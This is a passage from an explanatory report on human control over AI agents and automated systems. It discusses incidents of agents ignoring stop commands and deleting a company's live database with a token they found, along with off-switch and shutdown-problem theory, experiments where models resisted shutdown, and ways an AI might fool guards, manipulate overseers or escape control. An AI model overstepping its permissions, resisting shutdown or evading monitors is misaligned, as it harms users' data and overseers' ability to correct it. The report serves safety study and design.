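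The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records her explanation that the agent had lost the instruction during "context compaction", when the software shortens its record of a long conversation to fit the model's limits. Her operational control depended on a sentence in that record. Compaction would not have affected a separate program that held back every deletion until she approved it. The override then failed at the last step, the system's response, because the agent did not follow her stop commands. Ending the process on the host computer worked because it did not require the agent to follow a command.

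The second incident happened too fast for anyone to override. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. Abdelwahab, writing for the hosting company Railway, explains that the agent found an access token, a kind of digital key, on the user's machine. It used the token to send a deletion command, which Railway's system carried out as it would have for a person. The same command erased the backups, and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage.

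An automatic limit could have prevented this. If the token had not permitted deletions, or if Railway had required a second confirmation, the agent could not have deleted the data with one command. The backups were also exposed to a common-cause failure, since one command could destroy them along with the original data.

Railway later recovered the data. Customers had always had 48 hours to undo deletions made through its website, but deletions made by a program took effect at once. All deletions now have the 48-hour delay, Tom's Hardware reports. This extends the time for an override from nine seconds to two days, so even an inattentive owner has a good chance of noticing. In 2025, Replit, another platform for building software, had already introduced a seven-day period for restoring deleted databases (Palmer, 2025).

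### How reliable are automatic checks?

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that can read files and edit the current project freely, but has most of its other actions checked by a second AI model. The second model first makes a quick decision that errs towards blocking, then reasons at more length about any action it flagged. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but mistaken justification can't influence it.

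If the check blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or ends the run if no user is present. A false alarm therefore usually wastes one attempt, whereas on a factory robot it stops production.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a "sandbox", a restricted part of the computer, and needs approval only to act outside it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with 10,000 actions in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. Of these actions, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox, and a second agent reviews the other 720. It approves 713 and refuses seven, and only three of those refusals end with a question to the user.

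Both companies published error rates. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the two products independently, along with Qwen Code, in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*.

| Test | Bad actions missed | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: 52 real cases of an agent overstepping | 17% | 0.4% of 10,000 real actions |
| Anthropic: 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | 5.7% | As above |
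| Trębacz and colleagues: invented cases of overstepping | 9.7% | 0.9% of real requests |
| Yang and colleagues: Claude Code | 54% | 37% |
| Yang and colleagues: Codex | 93% | 10% |
| Yang and colleagues: Qwen Code | 80% | 31% |

Even the companies' own figures would at best meet SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level. The independent results are far worse, mainly because Yang and colleagues used requests that deliberately left unclear what the user had permitted. In one, the user asks the agent to delete old files from a set of experiments but doesn't say whose files it may delete. The agent tries to delete a colleague's files, and the check allows it.

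Of the 143 actions that exceeded the user's permission, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. No check could reliably enforce an unstated rule, and a stronger model did not consistently help. When the researchers added a sentence specifying which files, jobs or services the agent could touch, the share of the same actions that the checks missed fell to 8% for Claude Code, 20% for Qwen Code and 20% to 26% for Codex. The checks also blocked only 2% to 3% of permitted actions. When the agents repeated the tasks with the added sentence, they attempted nothing outside their permission in 384 runs.

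The added sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were more complete than most users' instructions. But the result suggests that an agent needs a stated operating domain as much as a car does. Anthropic's check had a related weakness, because in most of the misses Anthropic examined, it detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) may not have agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

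Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval. But Willison (2026) points out in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that the check still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He also doubts that any check could stop an agent from installing a malicious program whose installation command looks routine. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm. This resembles the engineers' preference for simple guards, because a password the agent doesn't have needs no AI to protect it. However, it rules out some of the work people want agents to do. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves.

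### What is a minimal risk state for software?

A program is easy to stop, but stopping it doesn't put its surroundings in order. A reasonable minimal risk state for an agent has four features:

- the data is complete and consistent;
- the people who depend on the service can use it, or know that they can't;
- neither the agent nor any helper agent is still acting;
- the agent no longer holds passwords or tokens that it could use.

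Engineers can often reverse what software did, which is an advantage over a ship. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes an approval system for coding agents that rolls back a blocked command and gives the agent the reason. But Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If each action independently carried that risk, an agent that took 200 actions would have an 80% chance of taking at least one irreversible action.

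*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) proposes giving agents more autonomy in stages as they prove reliable, with rollback available throughout. The paper uses an agent that answers customers' emails as an example but does not test the framework. Rollback has limits here, because nobody can take back an email that a customer has read. The agent could instead hold each message for a few minutes before sending it.

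### Halfway through moving a database

Suppose a hotel chain has an agent move its booking database to a new server. The agent has to:

1. close the website to new bookings, so that the data stops changing;
2. copy the records in 100 batches, at one minute per batch;
3. check the copy against the original;
4. connect the website's ten web servers to the new database one at a time, reopening bookings on each;
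5. delete the old database.

The chain usually takes 15 bookings a minute. During batch 60, someone halts the agent.

If the agent stops abruptly, no data is lost, because the old database is still complete. But the website remains closed, and the chain may lose 900 bookings an hour until somebody reopens it. Batch 60 may also be half copied, unless the agent copies each batch as a "transaction", a group of changes that the database makes either completely or not at all.

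Finishing batch 60 first would leave a clean point to resume from, but the website would still be closed. Finishing the whole copying step would take 40 more minutes and could lose another 600 bookings. If the agent was damaging records as it copied them, continuing would also damage more of the copy.

The best choice here is to undo step 1 by reopening the website with the old database. The copy will then go out of date, and the chain will have to update it or start again. The chain should not let the agent delete the unfinished copy, because an agent that had confused the two servers would delete the original.

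At other moments, a different choice is best.

| Halted during | Stopping dead | Undoing the steps | Finishing the current step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2, at batch 60 | Data safe, but website closed | Best: bookings reopen at once | Website closed for longer |
| Step 4, with six servers connected | Four servers still closed | Loses bookings made in the new database | Best: the other four reopen |
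| Step 5, before anything is deleted | Best: website works and both databases survive | Loses bookings made in the new database | Removes the old database as a fallback |

The chain therefore needs to decide on a minimal risk state for each step before the agent starts. If someone halted the agent because it was malfunctioning, a short program that engineers wrote and tested beforehand should do the winding down, even when finishing the step is best.

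Helper agents make it harder to stop the main agent's work. The main agent may have started several helpers to copy batches in parallel, and they may keep running after it stops. The stop command has to reach all of them, so software outside the main agent should keep a list of the helpers. Helpers also make automatic checks harder, because the main agent's instructions to a helper look like a user's request. Anthropic therefore checks the task when the main agent delegates it, and checks the helper's actions when the helper returns its results.

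If the chain leaves the passwords valid, a confused agent or an intruder could use them later, but if it withdraws them at once, the agent may be unable to finish connecting the web servers. The chain would usually halt the helpers, reach the safe state and then withdraw access. If an intruder may have taken control of the agent, the chain should withdraw access first and rely on a recovery program with its own password.

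The website should also tell guests that bookings are closed, and the engineer on duty needs a record of the steps the agent completed. Without it, an engineer who found four closed web servers during step 4 might reconnect them to the old database, and the chain could then sell the same room twice.

### What if nobody can list the harms in advance?

The hotel chain can plan for each step because it knows the task. A general-purpose agent may get a different task every hour, and its developer can't foresee all the ways those tasks could go wrong.

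Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish three strategies for making systems dependable. The first is to avoid faults, which they consider infeasible for AI. The second is to tolerate faults, by detecting and correcting errors before they cause a failure. The third is to make the wider system resilient, so that it recovers after a failure. Tolerating faults requires well-defined safety requirements, because a guard can't detect errors without a standard to check the system's behaviour against. General-purpose AI often lacks such requirements, so engineers have to rely more on resilience.

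The loss of PocketOS's database fits Bloomfield and Rushby's warning that failures often come from unexpected interactions between working components, and that analysts miss them by drawing the system's boundary too narrowly. The token, Railway's system and everything else worked as designed, except for the agent's decision to use the token. A safety assessment of the coding agent alone would probably not have included a forgotten token or the hosting company's rules for deleting backups. The recovery of the data and the new 48-hour delay are examples of resilience.

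Yang and colleagues' results show that a check can enforce many more limits once somebody has written them down, so the boundary between the two strategies can move. A company can write down the limits for tasks that its agents repeat and keep backups, delays and recovery plans for the rest.

Resilience accepts that some failures will happen, so Bloomfield and Rushby say it isn't directly applicable where a failure would be irreversible or have grave consequences for society. For such systems, they suggest using its techniques to detect near misses and give early warning. A blocked command can be a near miss. At Anthropic, the automatic check once stopped an agent from shutting down processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and deleting others, which would have destroyed AI training work in progress on hundreds of processors. Companies need to record such events to learn from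 them, but only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

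## What if a system has reason to avoid being switched off?

Engineers design off switches and fallbacks for failures that the controls themselves do not cause, such as a broken sensor or a neural network missing a pedestrian. Share traders, however, can respond to a control in advance, because they know at what point a trading halt will trigger and may gain by acting before then. An AI system that pursues a goal and has information about its own off switch could similarly have reason to act before the switch is used.

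### Why staying on can be useful

Suppose a robot's only goal is to fetch coffee. It succeeds 95% of the time if nobody interferes, but there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off on the way, which reduces its chance of success to 85.5%. If the robot can disable the switch without hindering its task, its chance returns to 95%. A machine that chooses whatever makes success most likely will therefore disable the switch, even if it has no fear of death or dislike of people. The computer scientist Stuart Russell put this as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", a line quoted in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026).

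Steve Omohundro made this argument in 2008. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised it in 2012 as "instrumental convergence", the claim that a few intermediate aims, including self-preservation, would help achieve a very wide range of goals. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) describes human oversight as a constant disadvantage to an agent that treats its goal as settled, because people might revoke the goal at any time. Clark accepts that the incentive can reverse for an agent that is unsure of its goal.

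Alexander Turner and colleagues give a mathematical version of this argument, in which most goals favour keeping options open. Suppose an agent can shut down or go on to reach one of nine other outcomes, and its goal is equally likely to rank any of the ten highest. Staying on is then best for nine goals in ten. But developers do not pick goals at random, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that a result about most possible goals is little help in predicting how a particular agent will behave. Clark also reports that the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who analysed randomly chosen desires, found a bias towards keeping options open but none towards self-preservation.

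These objections weaken the prediction that AI systems in general will resist shutdown, but they do not remove the coffee robot's incentive to do so, so a developer still needs a reason to believe that a particular system lacks that incentive.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked what would give a machine an incentive to leave its switch alone. Their machine aims to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can:

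- act at once, bypassing the person;
- switch itself off, which is worth 0;
- defer, by proposing the action and waiting while the person either allows it or switches the machine off.

Suppose an assistant program could cancel a subscription that its owner probably no longer uses. Cancelling is worth +10 to the owner with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is then worth

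0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.

If the owner always judges correctly, deferring is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, because the owner blocks the harmful cancellations. The program therefore does best by deferring, even though it is fairly confident that cancelling is right.

Now suppose the owner errs with probability *e*, whether the cancellation is good or bad. Deferring is worth

0.8 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.2 × *e* × 20 = 8 − 12*e*,

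which is more than 4 only while *e* is below one third. The more confident the program is, the fewer mistakes it takes to make acting alone the better choice.

| Program's confidence that cancelling is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Deferring is better if the owner errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2.0% |
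| 100% | 10 | 10 | Never better |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in general, deferring to a person who always chooses correctly is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the machine thinks both a good and a bad outcome are possible. If the machine is certain of the outcome, it has no reason to defer to anyone who might make a mistake.

Real reviewers can make almost enough mistakes to remove a system's reason to defer to them. Anthropic's testers approved about 86% of the dangerous commands planted in their coding sessions. If an owner approved 86% of bad cancellations and rejected 3% of good ones, deferring would be worth about 4.3, barely more than acting alone.

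Deferring to a person is not always desirable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an automated car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the toddler an off switch. Designers also cannot simply make a machine as uncertain as possible, because a machine that underrates its own information becomes less useful.

The model also covers only one decision, and the person's answer is the machine's only source of information about what the person wants. If it had another source, the machine might disable the switch, get the information there and then decide for itself. The model also includes no penalty for waiting for an answer. In the example, a perfect judge adds 4 to the value of the decision, so if waiting for an answer reduced that value by more than 4, the program would do better to decide without one.

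### Wrong beliefs and private knowledge

The program compares these values using its own beliefs, which may be wrong. Suppose it is 99% confident that cancelling is good, when the true probability is 80%, and the owner errs 5% of the time. The program calculates that acting is worth 9.7 and deferring 9.4, so it acts. In fact, acting is worth 4 and deferring 7.4, so the program's overconfidence leads it to bypass the owner when the owner's judgement would be useful.

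In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) considers this a serious weakness. The game was meant to spare designers from having to specify exactly what people want, but they must instead give the machine the right starting beliefs about what people want, which is presumably just as hard. In Neth's example, an assistant believes that a hotel booking is worth between −10 and 90 to its owner, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking an owner whose answers are always reliable is worth 40.5. If more than about 1.2% of the owner's answers are misleading, the assistant does better not to ask. Answers can mislead because the assistant mishears them, or because people deceive others or themselves about what they want.

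A well-informed assistant might be right to ignore an unreliable owner. Neth accepts that this can be rational but points out that it looks much worse if the assistant's beliefs are strange or the action is irreversible.

Other researchers have studied when a machine will still defer to a person who makes mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the machine's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human mistakes, and finds that it depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the person is not fully rational, the machine will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain, though the subscription example shows that uncertainty is not always enough.

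A machine may also know things that the person does not. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an assistant with a program for deleting files. The person knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, while the assistant knows which version the program was written for. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the program has these values:

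| | Program for version 1 | Program for version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Computer runs version 1** | +3 | −5 |
| **Computer runs version 2** | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks permission but can't say which program it has, the person should refuse on version 1 and agree on version 2, which gives an average value of (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs the version 1 program without asking and asks only about the other, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75. The best plan bypasses the person half the time, even though the person is perfectly rational and both want the same thing.

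If the assistant could tell the person which program it had, the person could decide every case correctly, for an average of (3 + 5) ÷ 4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring is among the best plans if the machine can pass on everything it has observed. Steps short of that, such as giving the person more information or allowing limited communication, sometimes make the machine defer less under the best plan. A very capable system might observe far more than it could explain in the time available.

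### Corrigibility and safe interruptibility

Uncertainty is only one way to remove the incentive to resist. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares and colleagues described a broader aim, a system that cooperates with attempts to correct it. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists their four conditions:

1. The system tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
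2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break.
4. It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down as it evolves.

Soares and colleagues modelled an agent that maximises expected utility, where utility is a numerical score for how good an outcome is. They proved that such an agent often has an incentive either to prevent people from pressing its shutdown button or to get them to press it. One remedy is to adjust the scores so that the agent is indifferent between continuing and shutting down. If it expects 100 points for continuing and none for shutting down, awarding it 100 points for shutting down removes its reason to block the button. With an award of 90, it would still have reason to block the button, and with 110 it would have reason to press the button itself.

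Even an award of exactly 100 does not meet all four conditions. The agent does equally well whether or not the button works, so it has no reason to give up anything to repair a broken one.

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied a different problem in *Safely interruptible agents* (2016), which is what a system learns from being interrupted. Suppose a warehouse robot earns points for delivering parcels, and staff stop it whenever it gets too close to a doorway. The robot earns less near doorways, so it may learn to avoid doorways or the staff.

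Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain that Orseau and Armstrong treat each stop as an interruption that temporarily forces the robot to behave differently. Orseau and Armstrong's proof covers learning methods that can work out the best behaviour while the robot is doing something else. If there are limits on how often people interrupt, these methods eventually learn the same behaviour they would have learned without interruptions. Interruptions therefore need not distort learning, but the proof does not show that a system able to plan ahead would leave its off switch alone.

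### Thornley's shutdown problem

In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) asks how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Three theorems in the paper suggest that this is hard.

An agent will try to keep its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers the outcome in which nobody presses it, and will try to get it pressed if it prefers the outcome in which someone does. This assumes, among other things, that the agent thinks at least one step ahead, has consistent preferences, and has no preference against manipulating the button.

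According to the second theorem, an agent discriminating enough to be useful will usually have such a preference. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it can discover zero to five in either a short run or a long one. If it is indifferent between three facts in a short run and three in a long run, it must prefer four facts in a long run to three in a short one. It can be indifferent in at most six of the 36 possible pairings of a short run with a long run. This assumes the agent can rank any two outcomes or treat them as equally good.

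The third theorem shows that an agent's patience affects how much it will give up to avoid shutdown. An agent that would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today is also willing to give up today's 50 to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering the 101 tomorrow. More patient agents are generally more useful, but they will sacrifice more to control the shutdown button.

Thornley doubts that training an agent to dislike manipulating its shutdown button could give developers much assurance, because they can't yet tell whether the agent has learnt a general aversion or has only learnt to avoid the tricks they trained against. The agent might still mislead people about its behaviour, create a decoy button or make a copy of itself that ignores the real one.

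Thorstad replies that a request to shut down changes the situation. A dog may prefer to eat something disgusting it has found but drop it when its owner says so. An agent that cares about human preferences should also treat an urgent request as evidence that continuing would do harm. Thorstad argues that Thornley's theorems therefore support fears of catastrophe only if we also assume that agents would care very little about what people want. This is a fair criticism of the theorems as predictions, but it is less reassuring as a basis for a safety case, because people want a shutdown button partly in case they have failed to make the agent care.

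Thornley's preferred solution is to drop the assumption that the agent can compare every pair of outcomes. The agent would have preferences only between runs of the same length, so it would have no reason to sacrifice anything for a longer run. Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, have trained small agents to behave roughly like this while collecting coins in simple grid worlds.

Thorstad objects that this approach reduces performance. If pressing a button would give such an agent three more moves, it chooses at random between the short game and the long one, no matter how many more coins it could collect in the long one. Whether the lost performance is acceptable depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines this approach with the off-switch game and argues that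 safe systems need both uncertainty and incomplete preferences.

Conitzer discusses the more unusual proposal of making shutdown the AI's main goal. Such a system would not resist being turned off, but it might first create other powerful systems to make sure it succeeded. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) points out the simpler problem that an agent that shuts itself down at the first opportunity is fairly safe but does no useful work.

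### What do experiments show?

Experiments have found that some AI models interfere with their own shutdown or keep going after being asked to stop. Researchers disagree about what this means. According to Thorstad, Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that clearer instructions eliminated the resistance in one prominent experiment, which suggests that the models had misunderstood what they were supposed to do. Thorstad concludes that people should state shutdown requests clearly and explain them, but that the results are weak evidence about systems that are close to causing a catastrophe.

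In tests by Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, models gave reasons for carrying on after a shutdown request that included unfinished work and doubts about whether the request was genuine. Biyani and colleagues caution that such statements do not establish a model's underlying motivation. They also studied only goals given to models in their instructions, so their results do not show how a model would behave if it had acquired a harmful goal in training.

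A misunderstanding is easier to fix than a settled tendency to resist being switched off. But a system that misunderstands a stop request can do as much damage before anyone fixes the problem, so the safety case has to cover both.

### What changes at each level of control?

Under operational control, the system could influence the person's decision instead of defying it. It might leave out a drawback or split a dangerous action into harmless-looking steps. The reviewer therefore needs independent sources of information that the system can't tamper with. For example, a payslip file is little use to a loan officer if the program can edit it.

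An override needs a stop mechanism that works without the system's cooperation and that the system can't disable. The stop command also needs authentication. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that can't check a request's source may ignore a genuine request or obey a forged one. An agent could also pass compliance tests perfectly by persuading its operator never to ask for a shutdown.

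Test results in general become harder to interpret, because statistical testing assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests and in use. Biyani and colleagues note that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. If a system always complied in tests it recognised, a million successes in those tests would not show how it behaved elsewhere.

An automated off switch faces a similar problem. Littlewood and Rushby's bound holds only if a fault in the guard does not make the main system more likely to misbehave. A system that searched the guard for faults and misbehaved only when it found one would break that condition. In the worst case, the chance of failure would rise to 1 in 100. Designers therefore need to be almost certain that the guard has no faults, and the system must be unable to alter it.

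Relying on a minimal risk state gives the system the most opportunity to avoid being switched off, because the system keeps operating after the decision to stop. A system that gained from staying on could keep reporting that stopping was still too dangerous. The developer can limit this by having something outside the system check whether it has reached the minimal risk state, and by setting a deadline after which a simpler controller takes over. For an AI agent, the check also has to cover its copies and helper agents.

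### Could people control a much more capable system?

McDermid's claim that human control is always possible depends on people being able to refuse to use a system. They can keep a ship in harbour, for example, but people who worry about much more capable AI doubt that refusal would always be possible.

The mathematician Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that people might keep intelligent machines in a subservient position by "turning off the power at strategic moments". If a system could anticipate those moments, people would have to outwit it to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that this might be no easier than beating AlphaGo, the program that defeated leading players at the board game Go.

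A system might also avoid being switched off by controlling the people who oversee it, while leaving their authority formally intact. Suppose its goal is the total welfare of a million people, ten of whom can switch it off. Controlling those ten, even if it ruined their lives, would reduce the total by about 1 in 100,000. If the system calculated that avoiding interference would raise total welfare by more than that, its goal would give it reason to take control of them. Clark makes a general version of this argument and concludes that a goal of human welfare does not by itself protect human control. The argument assumes that only the overseers are harmed and that the system sees no value in being corrected, so it does not apply to a system that is suitably uncertain about what people want.

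Loss of control does not require such planning. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) discusses why a simple off switch may not be enough, including distributed systems, human dependence and failure to detect the problem. For example, if a model runs on many companies' computers, no single switch stops it. If hospitals and power grids rely on the model, stopping it may do serious harm, so people who could switch it off might not dare to.

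These are possibilities rather than forecasts. Sienicki and Sienicki themselves say that each step towards a catastrophe needs its own evidence, and that a capable system need not resist intervention. Thorstad argues that the main arguments that shutdown would be difficult in a catastrophe depend on inadequately defended assumptions. Nobody has proved that people could not control much more capable systems. But the proofs that a machine will defer also rest on assumptions, such as a reliable human judge, that developers do not know how to guarantee.

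People therefore cannot always control an AI system by refusing to use it. Refusal works only if people recognise the danger in time, everyone able to run the system refuses, and it has not already acted on the outside world during development or testing. Governments have not settled how to meet these conditions. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists open questions about a national or international off switch for AI, including who should control it, when they should use it, and how far AI could spread before a switch became infeasible.

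McDermid's claim is easier to defend as a rule for developers that nobody should build or run a system unless people can keep control of it. The rule would have to apply well before release. Bloomfield and Rushby want early warnings to lead to controls on the most dangerous systems before they reach a critical stage of development. If a developer's tests suggested that its next model might be able to get around its off switch, the developer would have to refuse to train that model.

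## Is it still human control when nobody can intervene?

When a ship with no crew or remote operator leaves harbour, the last person able to affect the voyage may be whoever let it sail. In the University of York post, McDermid counts that person's decision as human control, whether the system relies on an automated off switch or a minimal risk state. Critics could reply that permission given in advance is only governance or trust. The disagreement is partly about words, but it could affect whether signing a safety case satisfies a law that requires "human control".

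### The case for counting permission as control

An engineer who demolishes a tower block with explosives can't stop it falling once the charges go off. People still call this a controlled demolition, because the engineer chose the moment, cleared the streets and calculated where the building would land. The engineer can predict the result well enough that nobody needs to intervene. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) similarly argues that people can be in control of an outcome without being close to it in space or time.

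People can also do more beforehand than say yes or no. The engineer Thomas Sheridan divided the job of supervising a machine into planning the task, teaching it to the computer, monitoring the work, intervening and learning from the result. Even if nobody can monitor or intervene, the other three functions remain. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) builds on this idea, proposing that an AI agent's user specify its purposes, its limits, the considerations it should weigh and when it must hand back to a person. The user would later inspect what the agent did and revise these instructions.

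Their example is an agent that handles email for the head of a research group and declines some meetings on her behalf. Each refusal seems reasonable, perhaps because the slot is taken. But over a week, the refusals fall disproportionately on students, who tend to ask at short notice. She would never have agreed to that pattern, and she could easily have missed it even if she had approved each refusal herself. An instruction to protect time for students might have prevented it, so control in advance can sometimes achieve what operational control does not.

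People also have more control if they often reconsider whether to let a system operate. Suppose a company runs 1,000 robotaxis that each make 20 trips a day, and an undiscovered fault injures someone once in 10,000 trips. If the company reviews the evidence weekly, the cars make 140,000 trips and injure about 14 people between reviews. With daily reviews, they injure about two people between reviews. When reviews are this frequent, suspending the service, as Waymo did during the San Francisco power cut, works rather like overriding the whole fleet. The ship's owner can't do this until the ship arrives.

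### Control, oversight or trust?

An airline passenger also decides beforehand and can't intervene afterwards, but the passenger trusts the airline rather than controlling the aircraft. The demolition engineer, unlike the passenger, can shape and predict what will happen. Machine learning systems on busy streets are much less predictable than falling buildings, so the people who approve them may have less control than the engineer, even if they have more than the passenger.

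*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) separates control from oversight. It defines control as operational work, done before or during a system's use, that aims to prevent failures. It defines oversight as work that is either done afterwards or part of policy and governance, and that mainly detects failures, corrects them or gives people reasons to avoid them in future.

A deployment decision is made early enough to count as control, but it is normally a governance decision, which makes it oversight. Manheim and Homewood's examples support this reading, since they class audits before deployment as oversight, and programmed limits and sandboxes as control. By the same reasoning, engineers who set the limit for an automated off switch exercise control in advance, while an authority that approves the switch exercises oversight. McDermid himself calls regulators' approval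 of safety cases a governance mechanism.

The classification also depends on whose control we mean. Manheim and Homewood quote a definition of control from management research as "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". A robotaxi company has this capacity if it can start its service, restrict it to certain streets and end it. A regulator has very little if it approves a type of car once and hears nothing more about it until after a crash.

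Oversight can prevent harm only if it leads to control. An audit that finds a fault helps only if somebody can then correct the system or keep it from running. Permission can also go out of date when a system's use changes. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a driverless car that pulls over and waits for instructions after a fault. Its designers may have assumed that someone on board would notice an error, but nobody is on board if the company starts using the car to deliver parcels.

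They add that neither control nor oversight can settle whether people should develop or deploy a particular kind of AI at all. For example, a safety case might show that a sentencing program works as its designers intended, but courts would still have to decide whether they should use one.

Although Baum and colleagues support control in advance, they acknowledge that written instructions and inspection records can become "oversight theatre", which looks like control but changes nothing. Their framework requires that people can express their reasons in a form the agent responds to, check its behaviour against those reasons, and correct it. They think the record of deployed agents suggests that current systems do not yet meet these requirements. They want to defer deployment of any high-risk agent that can't meet them.

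### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned the demand for "meaningful human control" over weapons into two conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

*Tracking* means that a system responds to the relevant human reasons and the facts that bear on them, so it would behave differently if either were different. One of their examples is a program that learned to distinguish photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It classified new pictures correctly, but it did so by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. Despite its good results, people therefore had no control over what it would do in a different setting.

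*A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024) lists four kinds of human reasons, from broad to specific: moral reasons such as respecting regulations, strategic reasons such as going home, tactical reasons such as overtaking, and operational reasons such as steering. A robotaxi passenger chooses the destination but not when to overtake. The car can still satisfy the tracking condition, because the relevant reasons may be those of designers or lawmakers.

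*Tracing* means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system can understand its capabilities and possible effects. That person must also be able to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which tracing fails because no single person has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility needed to prevent a disaster. A weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

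The table applies both conditions to the four levels.

| Level | Tracking requires | Tracing requires |
|---|---|---|
| Operational control | A judge whose own reasons determine the sentence | A judge who knows the program's limits and accepts responsibility for the sentence |
| Override | A driver who can correct the car in time | A driver who knows what the car may miss and accepts the duty to step in |
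| Automated off switch | A limit that matches the harm people want to prevent | An engineer or manager who knows what the switch may miss and answers for it |
| Minimal risk state | A fallback that responds to what has failed and who is nearby | A designer or operator who knows when the fallback is dangerous and answers for it |

A judge who automatically clicks "OK" fails the tracking condition despite having the final say. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian also failed it, because its software responded to a supposed side collision rather than to the person underneath. Knight Capital had a problem with the tracing condition, because nobody there had realised that one server still held the old trading code.

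By contrast, a shuttle on a fenced track might meet both conditions even if nobody could intervene. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that designers can make tracking easier with simpler surroundings, such as separate lanes for automated vehicles. An engineer who understood the shuttle and accepted responsibility for it would satisfy the tracing condition.

McDermid's claim is therefore reasonable for some systems in which nobody can intervene, but permission alone does not make it true. The people giving permission need to understand the system well enough to predict roughly what it will do, and the system has to respond to what matters to them. A company that approves a neural network without knowing when it is likely to fail arguably does not meet the tracing condition, even if it documents its decision carefully.

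Meeting both conditions does not make a system good. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander could have meaningful control over a weapon and deliberately use it for an unlawful attack.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Here, the nearest operator takes the blame, which protects the system's reputation.

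One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. No instrument in the control room showed the water level directly, so the operators had to infer it from a different tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water and shut off the remaining emergency pumps, and more than a third of the reactor's core melted. Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline.

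Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. But the control room's designers had given them misleading information, and the plant's managers had ignored weeks of trouble with the clogged pipe that started the accident. Blaming the operators drew attention away from people who had at least as much influence over the outcome.

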